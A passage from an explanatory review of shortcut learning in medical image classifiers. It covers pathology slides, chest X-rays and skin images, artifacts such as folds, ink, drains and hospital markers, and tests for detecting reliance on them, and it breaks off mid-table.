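In 2026, Carretero and colleagues varied the association between hospital and diagnosis in training sets of whole slides. Their four tasks were to distinguish benign from malignant skin tumors, lymph nodes with breast cancer from those without, two types of breast cancer, and two types of lung cancer. For each task, they used slides from two hospitals. The association, measured by Cramér's V, was set at five evenly spaced values from 0 to 1 in training and at 0 in the test set.

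If both hospitals and both diagnoses are equally common, a V of 0.5 means that the hospital correctly indicates the diagnosis on 75 percent of the training slides. At a V of 1, it does so on all of them, so a network can match the training labels equally well using signs of the hospital or signs of disease. A network that learned only to recognize the hospital would be right on half of the test slides.

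Carretero and colleagues tested six foundation models, leaving their weights unchanged and training only the part that combines the patches into a diagnosis. They used two designs for this part. ABMIL takes a weighted sum of the patches' features, as multiple instance learning commonly does. TransMIL also lets the patches' features influence one another. To reduce the role of chance, they drew ten random training sets for each setting and test group.

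Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for the two diagnoses, fell across models and datasets as the correlation between hospital and diagnosis in the training data increased. The decline was substantial in most settings. The test slides and the number of training slides did not change, so the correlation must be responsible. When the correlation was perfect (V = 1), though, part of the decline may come from unfamiliarity, because the networks never saw malignant slides from one hospital or benign slides from the other.

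To summarize the results, Carretero and colleagues calculated the area under the curve of balanced accuracy B plotted against V, which they call the AUCC:

AUCC = Σ (Bₜ + Bₜ₋₁) / 2 · (Vₜ − Vₜ₋₁)

If balanced accuracy at the five levels is 90, 88, 85, 78 and 60 percent, the AUCC is 81.5. A model with 81.5 percent at every level would have the same AUCC, even though the correlation doesn't affect its accuracy. A low value can therefore mean either a steep decline or poor performance from the start.

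These are the values for ABMIL, rounded to whole numbers:

| Foundation model | Skin | Lymph nodes | Breast | Lung |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CONCH | 88 | 79 | 89 | 84 |
| KEEP | 82 | 55 | 86 | 83 |
| Virchow2 | 89 | 65 | 67 | 68 |
| UNI-2 | 88 | 64 | 67 | 69 |
| H-Optimus-1 | 82 | 56 | 65 | 67 |
| Kaiko | 83 | 62 | 62 | 63 |

CONCH and KEEP had the best robustness indexes of the six models. *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (2025) introduced a second measure, which tests how tightly slides from the same center cluster together, and CONCH and KEEP did best on that too. Both learned from images paired with text, while the other four learned from images alone. The text may have helped, since a description of a slide is more likely to mention the disease than the shade of the stain.

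However, good features did not guarantee a good result, as KEEP had the lowest ABMIL score on lymph nodes. The method of combining patches also mattered. ABMIL had a higher average AUCC than TransMIL for five of the six models, though the overall difference was only 1.2 points.

Carretero and colleagues also tried to remove the center signature with ComBat, a correction originally developed for measurements of gene activity. It estimates how each center shifts and stretches the features, then undoes those changes. The AUCC fell in 34 of 48 combinations of model, dataset and design, and rose in the other 14. Half of the declines were smaller than one point, and the average change was −0.63, so in most cases ComBat was more ineffective than harmful. But it lowered KEEP's score on breast cancer with ABMIL by 8.5 points, and raised CONCH's score on lymph nodes with TransMIL by 7.8.

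One likely reason for the poor results is that ComBat can't easily separate the effect of the hospital from that of the diagnosis when the two are correlated. If nearly all the malignant slides come from one hospital, the difference between the hospitals' average features includes much of the difference between malignant and benign tissue. Subtracting the hospital difference can then remove some of the information that distinguishes malignant from benign tissue.

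The experiment removes the correlation in the test set. It does not reverse it, so it probably understates how badly these classifiers could fail. Suppose that hospitals and diagnoses are balanced and that accuracy within each group stays the same. Then

accuracy after reversal = 2 · (accuracy without correlation) − (accuracy with the training correlation)

A classifier that is 90 percent accurate with the training correlation and 75 percent accurate without it would fall to 60 percent if the correlation were reversed. The earlier fold example follows the same rule, with accuracies of 93, 72 and 51 percent. The 2024 experiment by Kömen, Dippel and colleagues, which reversed the correlation between cancer and hospital, is closer to the worst case.

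In other respects, Carretero and colleagues' experiment is harsher than ordinary practice. The natural V between hospital and diagnosis was at most 0.07 in their four tasks, so a classifier trained on all the available slides would have gained little by using the hospital as a cue. The training sets were also small, particularly for breast cancer, where only 39 slides showed the rarer type. The results are good evidence that a strong correlation between hospital and diagnosis damages a classifier, but they don't show that classifiers already in use have this problem.

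### Pen marks

Schüffler, Yarlagadda and colleagues note in *Overcoming an annotation hurdle* that pathologists routinely outline cancerous areas on the glass with a pen, for example to show which tissue to use for molecular tests. Ink can therefore be much more strongly correlated with cancer than folds are likely to be, because pathologists draw the outlines in response to what they see on the slide, whereas folds form before anyone has examined it.

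Berman, Orchard and colleagues (2023), in *SliDL*, warn that a network may simply learn to recognize pen marks, which would make it useless in practice because nobody has marked a new slide before its diagnosis. Schreiber, Denholm and colleagues (2023) give a similar warning in *Rapid Artefact Removal and H&E-Stained Tissue Segmentation*. Neither group tested whether a diagnostic classifier does this. Much like the fold shortcut, the pen-mark shortcut is plausible, but no published experiment appears to demonstrate it.

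Schreiber and colleagues show that ink on slides can easily end up in a classifier's input. They applied Otsu thresholding, a common way to separate tissue from empty glass by brightness, to 30 slides with pen or scanner marks. It did not exclude the marks from any of the slides. Their method keeps only pixels whose red and blue values are both clearly higher than their green value, as in stained tissue. It removed the marks completely from 29 slides and failed on the other, where the ink was pink like the stain.

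Many developers exclude marked areas before training, according to Schüffler and colleagues. This gives researchers fewer chances to observe the shortcut, as it does with folds.

### Compression and color in a colorectal dataset

NCT-CRC-HE-100K is a widely used set of 100,000 colorectal patches in nine classes, including fat, mucus, muscle, normal bowel lining and tumor. A companion test set has 7,180 patches from 50 other patients. Ignatov and Malivenko (2024) found in *NCT-CRC-HE* that the level of JPEG compression differs between classes. Many patches of fat and empty background have the blocky pattern of heavy compression, with an estimated quality setting of 30 to 60 percent. For debris and normal lining, the estimated setting was above 70 percent. All the patches are now TIFF files, so the file type doesn't show that they were once compressed as JPEGs.

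The classes also differ in color. Ignatov and Malivenko measured how well classifiers could do with very little information about the tissue:

| Information used | Accuracy on the test set |
| --- | --- |
| None (random guessing) | 11.1% |
| Average red, green and blue values | 53.8% |
| Distribution of each color (48 numbers) | 82.2% |
| Features from a network trained on everyday photographs | 92.2% |
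| Small network trained on the patches themselves | 97.7% |

The small network did better than several pathology foundation models, so a high score on this dataset is weak evidence that a model has learned to interpret tissue.

Some color differences reflect the tissue itself, though. A patch full of immune cells, with their many blue-purple nuclei, should be bluer than one of muscle, so a classifier that uses this difference is relying on a real but crude property. Other differences are clearly artificial. Almost half of the debris patches in the test set have an exaggerated blue tint, probably because of a mistake in color normalization. Most of the background patches are so corrupted that they contain no biological information, yet a classifier can identify 99.5 percent of them from their average color.

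To test whether classifiers used these traces, Ignatov and Malivenko recompressed the test patches. At 20 percent quality, accuracy fell by 8.9 points for DeepCMorph, a larger network Ignatov helped develop, but by only 1.7 points for the small one. They conclude that large networks trained on this dataset tend to rely on such low-level image properties.

That is plausible, but heavy compression also destroys detail, so it can reduce the accuracy of a network that has never used compression as a clue. At a setting of 40 percent, which is within the range Ignatov and Malivenko estimated for fat and background patches, accuracy fell by only 1.9 and 1.1 points. The direction of the errors would be more informative, because a network with a compression shortcut should tend to mistake compressed tumor for fat or background, but they report only overall accuracy for this test. It is reasonable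 to suspect that networks use the well-documented spurious correlation as a shortcut, but this has not been confirmed.

### The amount of tissue in a patch

Cutting an image into patches can create a spurious correlation. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Patch-wise Tumor Classification on High-Resolution Multimodal Images*, Asaad, Shadaydeh and Denzler (2025) used images from nonlinear microscopy, a laser technique, rather than scans of stained slides. They labeled a patch "tumor" if any pixel showed tumor. Because the tumors were large and compact, tumor patches tended to be full of tissue, while other patches were often mostly background.

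A standard network was tested on patches divided into four groups, according to whether they contained tumor and whether tissue covered at least 10 percent of the patch. Its average accuracy for the two labels was 93.5 percent, but its accuracy on the worst group was 63.8 percent. With a cutoff of 3 percent tissue, worst-group accuracy was 48.9 percent.

Asaad and colleagues conclude that the network used the amount of tissue as a shortcut. It did relatively badly on tumor patches with little tumor and on healthy patches with a lot of tissue, as a network with this shortcut would. However, these patches may also just be harder to classify. A patch with less than 3 percent tissue has very little tumor to detect, and healthy tissue can resemble a tumor in a way that empty background can't. The amount of tissue is also partly legitimate evidence, because a patch with no tissue can't contain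 a tumor.

Changing the training raised worst-group accuracy, which suggests that difficulty is only part of the explanation. With a method that counteracts unequal group sizes, worst-group accuracy rose to 80.9 percent at the 10 percent cutoff and 76.4 percent at the 3 percent cutoff, while average accuracy fell to 90.9 and 88.6 percent, respectively. More than half of the improvement could be achieved without this method, by training the standard network as before and choosing the version with the best worst-group accuracy, rather than the best average accuracy, on a separate set of patches.

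### When the shortcut is biological

Classifiers can also use shortcuts unrelated to slide preparation. *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images* (Dawood, Branson et al., *Nature Biomedical Engineering*, 2026) examined networks that predict biomarkers, such as gene mutations, from images of tumors. These predictions could be a cheap alternative to molecular tests. The study found strong correlations among biomarkers and other features of the disease in the training data. The networks learned the combined signal of these correlated features instead of isolating the signal of the biomarker they were supposed to predict.

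The University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology* notes, for example, that mutations in the gene BRAF often occur in tumors with microsatellite instability (MSI), an accumulation of unrepaired DNA errors. A network can therefore predict a BRAF mutation from signs of MSI, and it will be wrong when a tumor has only one of the two. The researchers analyzed samples from more than 8,000 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer. Accuracy fell substantially among patients who were alike in a feature such as MSI or tumor grade. For some biomarkers, the networks scored just over 80 percent, compared with about 75 percent for a prediction based on tumor grade alone, which pathologists already assess.

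MSI is a property of the tumor, not an artifact, so more careful cutting or scanning would not remove its correlation with BRAF mutations. Testing at another hospital may not reveal the problem, because the two probably occur together there as well. Howard and colleagues found that networks predicted BRAF mutations in colorectal cancer about as well when the hospitals were kept apart. The Warwick study suggests that a prediction can pass this test and still depend on a shortcut.

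Testing at new hospitals is better at exposing shortcuts based on center signatures than those based on correlated biological features. To rule out both, a developer also needs to compare patients who share the correlated biological feature.

### Tumor detection and harder predictions

Some tasks are more vulnerable to shortcuts than others. In *Deceptive learning in histopathology*, Shahamatdar and colleagues (2024) found that networks had learned trustworthy ways of detecting tumors, but were less trustworthy when predicting mutations from images. Howard and colleagues found a similar pattern when they kept each hospital's images out of either the training or the test data. This made little or no difference to the accuracy of tumor grade predictions in kidney and head and neck cancer, while the accuracy of several mutation predictions fell to chance.

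This fits the earlier fold example, in which the classifier relied on folds mainly when the signs of disease were faint. Pathologists can see a tumor and judge its grade under the microscope, but many mutations cause no obvious change in how the tissue looks.

Some foundation models also perform fairly well despite changes in color. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation on the performance* describes controlled experiments on soft tissue tumors, in which several of seven models were robust to different stains and scanners, especially when the training set included a few slides with varied stains. This is good evidence that a classifier can still work after a change of stain, but weaker evidence about shortcuts, which depend on whether the stain was correlated with the diagnosis in training.

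Shortcuts can also affect tumor detection. The patch that a model called normal because of its hospital was clearly malignant, and Carretero and colleagues found that accuracy fell on tasks that included detecting cancer in lymph nodes. A strong enough correlation can evidently mislead a classifier even when a pathologist would easily see the disease.

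## Artifact shortcuts documented in radiology and dermatology

Radiology and dermatology have clearer cases of artifact shortcuts than pathology does, because researchers there have paired artifacts with the opposite label. They swapped markers between two X-rays, drew ink around harmless moles, and divided skin images so that rulers appeared with cancer in training and with benign lesions in testing. In the ruler test, one classifier's AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.53, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

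Most of these studies appeared between 2018 and 2023 and examined research models, though one tested a product approved for the European market. None recorded harm to a patient, but they did not follow patients to look for it.

### Chest drains in images of collapsed lungs

In a pneumothorax, air gets between the lung and the chest wall and can make the lung collapse. The common treatment is a drain, a tube that lets the air out and is easy to see on an X-ray. X-rays taken during treatment are often still labeled "pneumothorax," so drains and the label tend to appear together in hospital archives.

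Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a network trained on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health. A radiologist reviewed the network's mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no chest drain. The radiologist then labeled the test images and found drains in 80 percent of the collapsed lungs. The network's overall AUROC was 0.87, but it was 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and only 0.77 for those without.

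The network therefore did worst on patients without a drain, who most needed a diagnosis. An untreated collapsed lung can be fatal, and patients with a drain are already receiving treatment.

The gap doesn't prove that the network used drains. Doctors are more likely to drain a large collapse, which is also easier to see, although a working drain should shrink it. But the same gap appeared in a second dataset. Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, trained networks on up to 24,000 X-rays from CheXpert, another public collection. Each test set had 300 images with a collapsed lung and 300 without, and only the share of collapsed lungs with drains varied. These are the AUROC values after training on 24,000 images:

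| Collapsed lungs in the test set | CheXpert | ChestX-ray14 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All with drains | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Half with drains | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| None with drains | 0.77 | 0.66 |

More training data barely narrowed the gap on CheXpert, which was 10 points with 4,000 training images and 8 points with 24,000. The gap was 16 points on ChestX-ray14, which was not used in training, probably because drains look much the same at any hospital and the shortcut therefore transferred better than the signs of disease did. A test at a new hospital could therefore miss this shortcut if most of the collapsed lungs there also had drains.

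Neither study reversed the correlation. In the tests by Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues, no image without a collapsed lung had a drain. A reversal would require X-rays of patients who still have a drain after their lung has re-expanded, and a network with this shortcut should misclassify those X-rays as showing a collapsed lung.

Both studies used research models. A year before the first appeared, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) warned in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* that such a model might miss emergency department patients with a collapsed lung because nobody had treated them yet.

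### Hospital and scanner cues for pneumonia

Zech and colleagues mainly studied pneumonia, using 158,323 chest X-rays from three US sources. Of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital, 34.2 percent were labeled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2 percent of those from the NIH and 1.0 percent of those from Indiana University. Many Mount Sinai patients were too ill to go to the radiology department, and the software that labeled their images also counted pneumonia that radiologists had mentioned only as a possibility.

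Because of this difference, a rule that used only the hospital and ignored the X-ray had an AUROC of 0.861 on the pooled Mount Sinai and NIH images. A network trained on both collections reached 0.931 on new pooled images, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone. The pooled score could be higher than both because most pairs of one image with pneumonia and one without had one image from Mount Sinai and the other from the NIH. On images from Indiana, the network scored 0.815.

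A separate network identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9 percent of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side. Cropping out the token would not have stopped a network from identifying the hospital. When Zech and colleagues divided 100 NIH images into 49 regions each, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95 percent certainty.

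Training at a single hospital doesn't remove such cues either. At Mount Sinai, a network made no errors in distinguishing portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department, across 6,254 images. The two areas used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency images were archived with black and white inverted. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1 percent) than in the emergency department (32.8 percent).

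To test whether networks exploit such differences, Zech and colleagues built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Pneumonia always affected 5 percent of the total, but its distribution between the hospitals varied:

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUROC, same two hospitals | AUROC, Indiana |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
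| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

Any imbalance between the hospitals raised the score on new images from those hospitals, but none of the gain carried over to Indiana. The imbalance may also have made the networks worse at Indiana, but this is less certain. Only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, so each score there could be off by about 0.09 in either direction.

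The first row also shows that Cramér's V can be low even when an artifact is strongly associated with a diagnosis. Ninety-nine percent of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, and the odds of pneumonia were about 110 times as high there as at the NIH. Yet V between hospital and diagnosis is only 0.22, because V stays low when the disease is rare and the artifact is common. In the invented fold example, where cancer and benign slides were equally common, V was 0.8 even though the odds ratio was smaller, with the odds of cancer 81 times as high on folded slides as on flat ones. A low V is therefore reassuring only if the diagnoses are about equally common.

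The study simulated a screening program but did not deploy one. Its Indiana test removed the hospital cue instead of reversing it, and a reversal would probably have reduced the model's performance more.

### Markers and posture in COVID-19 detection

In 2020, many researchers trained networks to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Images of the new disease were scarce, so the researchers often took positive images from one source and negative ones from another. Any difference between the two sources then correlated perfectly with the diagnosis.

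In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt models of this kind. The 408 positive images came from figures in scientific papers and from websites, and the negative images came from ChestX-ray14. The models did well on new images from these sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

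The team checked other explanations for the drop in performance. The drop also occurred with simpler networks and when models were tested with a stricter label, which counted an image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 on it. Models trained instead on the Spanish images, where both diagnoses came from the same region, also scored high on test images from their own dataset and low on images from elsewhere.

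DeGrave and colleagues then tested the suspected artifacts, the letters and tokens that mark a patient's left or right side, which looked different in the two sources. They swapped these markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The network's log-odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative image, multiplying the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the positive image, dividing the odds by almost 300. As a control, the team swapped 1,000 randomly chosen patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's score as much as the marker swap did, and only four raised the negative image's score more.

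Posture had a similar effect. Shoulders tended to appear at the upper edge of the positive images and slightly lower in the negative ones. Moving the shoulders of a negative image into its top corners multiplied the predicted odds of COVID-19 by about 700.

Each edit leaves the lungs unchanged but makes the marker or shoulders suggest the opposite diagnosis, which reverses the correlation for that image. The results are strong evidence that the network used the artifacts, but they come from individual X-rays, so they don't show how often a swapped marker would change a diagnosis.

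Some shortcuts may also have survived the test on outside images. In both collections, networks could recognize a patient's sex and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back. If either was correlated with COVID-19 in both collections, it would have inflated the score on outside images too. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of the models' performance came from genuine signs of disease, which is a reasonable inference, but they did not measure the share directly.

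According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, the team built and checked hundreds of replicas of other groups' models, because those groups had published instructions for making their models but not the trained models themselves. The Allen School (2021), the computer science school where the team worked, described diagnostic errors as a risk if hospitals adopted such tools. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* cites a review from a year into the pandemic that found a lack of clinically viable models, and it names shortcut learning as a major reason.

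How people assemble a dataset seems to matter a great deal. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* compared four collections of COVID-19 X-rays. In COVIDx, which computer scientists assembled, positive and negative images differed in sharpness and contrast. The other three, curated by medical professionals, had no such differences, though they could still contain other shortcuts.

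### Ultrasound marks and centered skin lesions

Shortcuts also affect programs that outline organs or lesions. Lin and colleagues, who erased measurement marks from fetal ultrasound images, also ran their program on 110 recordings of real examinations. In each, the examiner froze the picture and then added text and marks, and the program's outline changed even though the anatomy on the screen did not. The average Dice score between the outlines before and after the marks appeared was 0.82 to 0.95, depending on the body part. A version trained on images without marks was more stable, scoring 0.95 to 0.99.

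Lin and colleagues also found that the position of a skin lesion can be a shortcut. Photographers usually place the lesion in the middle of the picture, so a network trained on ordinary images learned to treat the edges as healthy skin. When the team cut the test images into quarters, which put many lesions at the edge, the network often failed to outline them. A network trained on similarly cropped images did not have this problem. All of these were research models.

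### Surgical ink around moles

Doctors sometimes mark a suspicious mole with violet ink before removing it. Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, tested how this ink affects a network approved as a medical device in Europe and trained on more than 120,000 magnified skin images.

The researchers photographed the same 130 lesions with and without ink. They also cropped the marked pictures so that little besides the lesion remained:

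| Images | Melanomas detected (of 23) | Benign moles wrongly flagged (of 107) | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without ink | 22 | 17 | 0.969 |
| With ink | 23 | 58 | 0.922 |
| With ink, cropped | 23 | 3 | 0.993 |

Ink raised the network's scores for benign moles, pushing 41 more of them over the cutoff for melanoma. It also raised the scores of melanomas, which preserved much of the ranking, so the AUROC fell only slightly.

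Every lesion in the second row had ink, so ink could not distinguish the diagnoses there. Combining the rows shows the effect of a correlation between ink and diagnosis. The network would classify 113 of the 130 lesions correctly if only the melanomas had ink, but 71 (55 percent) if only the benign moles had it.

The paired photographs leave little doubt that ink caused the errors, but the reason is less certain. Winkler and colleagues suggest that ink was more common in the training images of melanomas than in those of benign moles, which would make this a true shortcut, but they report no count to confirm it. Bluish color is also one of the signs of melanoma, so a network could mistake violet ink for disease even if it had never seen a marked mole.

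The network raised fewer false alarms on the cropped pictures than on the original pictures without ink, so something besides ink in the surrounding skin, or the apparent size of the lesion, must also have caused false alarms.

This is the only system among these cases with regulatory approval. The researchers marked the moles for the experiment, and their results don't show how often clinicians used the product on marked moles in practice or whether the markings led to any unnecessary operations.

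### Trap sets

The most thorough reversals come from skin images. In *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020) labeled seven artifacts by hand in 2,594 images from ISIC, a large public archive, and 872 images from a teaching atlas. The artifacts were dark corners, hair, the edge of the gel used for imaging, gel bubbles, rulers, ink and colored patches stuck to the skin.

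They then divided the ISIC images into "trap sets", in which an artifact mostly accompanies one diagnosis in training and the other in testing. To make dark corners suggest cancer, for example, they put most malignant lesions with dark corners in the training set and most benign lesions with dark corners in the test set. A computer searches for a division that does this for many artifacts at once. The images stay unaltered, which avoids the unnatural edges that digital editing can leave.

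Inception-v4, a standard network, had an AUROC of 0.863 when training and test images came from an ordinary split, but 0.526 with trap sets. ResNet-18, a smaller network, scored 0.447 with trap sets, so it ranked benign lesions above malignant ones more often than not. Both had done very well on validation images with the same correlations as the training images.

Despite the collapse, the networks appear to have learned something about cancer. After training on the trap set, Inception-v4 still scored 0.785 on images from the atlas, compared with 0.835 after ordinary training. It evidently detected real signs of disease but relied on the artifacts when the two conflicted.

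Bissoto, Barata and colleagues (2022), in *Artifact-based Domain Generalization of Skin Lesion Models*, used a larger set of ISIC images and made the strength of the trap adjustable. The table below shows the correlation between each artifact and malignancy. For two yes-or-no categories, the size of the correlation equals Cramér's V, and its sign is positive when the artifact is more common in malignant lesions.

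| Artifact | Ordinary training set | Strongest trap, training | Strongest trap, testing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dark corners | +0.12 | +0.36 | −0.44 |
| Ruler | +0.14 | +0.35 | −0.34 |
| Hair | −0.10 | −0.28 | +0.30 |
| Gel border | 0.00 | +0.18 | −0.35 |
| Ink | +0.02 | +0.10 | −0.11 |
| Gel bubbles | +0.06 | +0.06 | +0.05 |
| Colored patches | −0.14 | −0.06 | −0.32 |

With the strongest trap, an ordinarily trained network had an AUROC of 0.58. The researchers then changed only the test images, replacing the skin around each lesion with random noise and enlarging the lesion to fill the picture. The network's AUROC rose to more than 0.72, which makes it unlikely that the lesions in the trap test were simply harder to diagnose.

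No single artifact in the training set had a correlation above 0.36, far less than the 0.8 in the fold example. Several moderate correlations can evidently cause a serious failure if they all reverse together, but the result doesn't show how much damage one of them would do alone. Rulers, which dermatologists use to measure lesions, probably contributed, since their correlation changed from +0.35 to −0.34, but dark corners and hair may have contributed too.

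Ink had almost no correlation with cancer in the ordinary ISIC training set. This is some evidence against the explanation Winkler and colleagues proposed for their product's false alarms, though the product's training images may have been quite different.

Colored patches are the clearest case of an artifact that suggests a benign lesion. They appear mainly in pictures of children, whose moles are rarely cancerous, so they are correlated with the benign label. The trap sets provide little evidence about their effect, because patches were negatively correlated with malignancy in both training and testing. Nauta and colleagues tested the effect directly in 2022 by digitally adding patches to images of malignant lesions. Their classifier then mistook more of the cancers for benign lesions, which is more dangerous than mistaking benign lesions for cancer.

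All of these classifiers were research models except the network that Winkler and colleagues tested.

### How weak a correlation can be

Networks also learn correlations much weaker than those in the trap sets. Bissoto, Barata and colleagues (2023), in *Even Small Correlation and Diversity Shifts Pose Dataset-Bias Issues*, added a small colored square to the border of every training image, using both everyday photographs and skin images of melanomas and benign lesions. One color matched one label in 52 to 80 percent of the images, equivalent to a V between 0.04 and 0.6 in balanced data.

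Networks trained with a stronger correlation between the squares' colors and the labels did better on test images with the same color scheme and worse when the scheme changed. The effect was present even when colors and labels matched only 52 to 60 percent of the time. It grew steadily with the correlation, with no threshold below which the squares made no difference.

This matters for tissue folds because they probably correlate only weakly with diagnosis in most collections. But even an optimal classifier would use the squares a little, so some response to a weak clue is not necessarily excessive.

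When the test images had no squares, or squares in new colors, accuracy hardly depended on the correlation in training. Bissoto and colleagues concluded that the networks had learned the real features along with the shortcut. This agrees with the results from the trap sets and is more encouraging than the results of Shah and colleagues, whose networks ignored every complex feature when a simple one was available.

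The encouraging result may not apply to folds or drains. Every training image had a square, so the network could not learn to link a missing square to any diagnosis, but a network may learn to treat a missing fold or drain as evidence against disease.

### Research from 2025 and 2026

Recent work pays more attention to shortcuts that people can't see. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, trained research models on data in which disease was correlated with the patient's sex. The tasks included detecting fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays and Alzheimer's disease on brain scans. Networks can often predict a patient's sex from such images, even though clinicians generally cannot.

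The team compared the image regions that mattered to the diagnostic network with those that mattered to a network trained to recognize sex. Their measures of overlap varied with how strongly sex and disease were correlated in the training data, as expected if the diagnostic network was using sex as a shortcut. Sex is a patient characteristic, not an artifact, and the researchers set the imbalance themselves, so the study does not document a new artifact shortcut found in practice.

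The older problems persist. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) still names hospital-specific artifacts and traces of patient care among the causes of failures that a good average score conceals. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that subtle differences in how an image was taken can lower a classifier's performance without triggering software that looks for unusual images. Both rely on earlier studies for these points, so they are better evidence of what researchers consider unsolved than of new failures.

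The systems described so far are all specialized networks. General multimodal models, which answer questions about many kinds of images, learn from much more varied data, so one hospital's markers should affect them less. They could still have learned to associate ink or rulers in pictures of moles with melanoma, but none of these studies tested for this.

### How these artifacts compare with a tissue fold

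Bissoto, Valle and Avila trained networks to recognize the seven skin artifacts, with AUROCs between 0.85 and 0.98. The networks could detect colored patches just as well when a black box covered 90 percent of the image. Like these artifacts, folds are easy to exploit because a network can easily recognize them, they vary with local practice, and a random split hides their correlation with the label.

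The main difference is how the artifact comes to go with the diagnosis:

| Artifact | Why it is in the image | What connects it to the label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chest drain | Treatment | The diagnosis itself |
| Surgical ink, ruler | A clinician marks or measures a lesion | The clinician's suspicion |
| Side marker, scanner traces | Routine imaging | The hospital or department |
| Colored patch | Routine photography | The group of patients |
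| Tissue fold | Cutting and mounting | The laboratory, type of specimen or selection of slides |

Clinicians place drains and draw ink marks because of what they already believe about the diagnosis. These artifacts can therefore correlate strongly with the diagnosis, and the correlation has the same direction at most hospitals. The same is true of pathologists' pen marks. Folds do not result from a belief about the diagnosis, so they are likely to correlate more weakly with it, and they could go with cancer at one laboratory and with benign tissue at another.

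The shortcuts would also fail at different times. A program that relies on drains is unreliable from its first day in an emergency department, because the patients it should find have not been treated yet. Folds are about as common on new slides as on old ones from the same laboratory, so a classifier that relies on them might fail only after the laboratory changes its practice or another hospital starts using the classifier.

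Folds are also harder to remove because they are part of the tissue. Ink and rulers usually lie beside the lesion, where cropping can exclude them.

Side markers in X-rays are the closest parallel to tissue folds, because nobody places them in response to a suspected disease. But a marker looks much the same on most of a hospital's images, while every laboratory produces both folded and flat slides, so a fold is a much poorer clue to where an image came from.

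These cases make it more likely that a network would use folds if they were strongly correlated with a diagnosis, but they are not evidence that folds are correlated this way in real collections. A fold would be more like an ink mark if people kept or discarded folded slides according to the diagnosis.

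## How to find out whether a classifier relies on an artifact

A developer who suspects that a classifier relies on folds can count how often folds appear with each diagnosis, compare accuracy on folded and flat slides, check whether the model's internal features represent folds, or change the folds and see whether the prediction changes. Only the last test shows directly that folds affect the prediction. The other three take less work and help the developer decide whether to run it.

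| Test | What it needs | What it shows | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Artifact against label | A record of which slides have the artifact | Whether a shortcut is available | Whether the classifier uses it |
| Accuracy by group | The same record, plus predictions on test slides | Where the classifier fails | Why it fails there |
| Probing | The model's internal features | Whether the features contain the artifact | Whether this affects the prediction |
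| Changing the artifact | Matched images with and without it | How much it changes the prediction | Artifacts nobody thought to change |

### Predicting the diagnosis from the artifact alone

A developer can run the first test without a trained classifier, by tabulating the artifact against the label and then measuring how well the artifact alone predicts the label. This score is the artifact-only baseline.

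At the second invented hospital, folds appear on 90 percent of cancer slides and 10 percent of benign ones, so predicting from folds alone gives a baseline of 90 percent. The best classifier for that hospital's data scored 93.0 percent, and most of its success could come from folds. If folds appeared on 60 percent of cancer slides and 40 percent of benign ones, the baseline would be 60 percent, and folds alone could not explain a score of 90 percent.

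A high baseline doesn't prove that the classifier uses folds, and a low baseline for a single artifact doesn't rule out reliance on artifacts, because several weak predictors can combine into a strong one. A better baseline combines everything that is easy to measure, such as folded area, blur, ink and scanner model, and is tested on new slides.

Another version hides the disease and keeps the rest of the image. In *Open-source framework for detecting bias and overfitting for large pathology images*, Sildnes, Shvetsov and colleagues (2026) cite a COVID-19 classifier that did just as well after researchers removed most of the lung tissue from the X-rays. This is harder with folds, because a fold is itself tissue and may contain tumor. A developer could reduce each fold to an outline or a few numbers, such as its length and area.

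Errors in the fold counts can make the correlation look weaker than it is. Suppose a program flags 60 percent of folded slides and 5 percent of flat ones at this hospital. The measured Cramér's V would be 0.47 instead of the true 0.8. Labeling a few hundred slides by hand avoids this problem and may not require a pathologist. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues asked two data science students with no medical imaging experience to label chest drains independently. The students discussed their disagreements and discarded any image they couldn't agree on.

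### Accuracy by group

The table below shows how four invented classifiers would perform on folded and flat slides. The first ignores folds, and the second is the best rule for the hospital's training data. For the third, a fold makes the visible signs of disease half as strong. For the fourth, a fold looks a little like cancer, although the two were uncorrelated in the training data.

| Group | Ignores folds | Fold shortcut | Fold hides disease | Fold resembles cancer |
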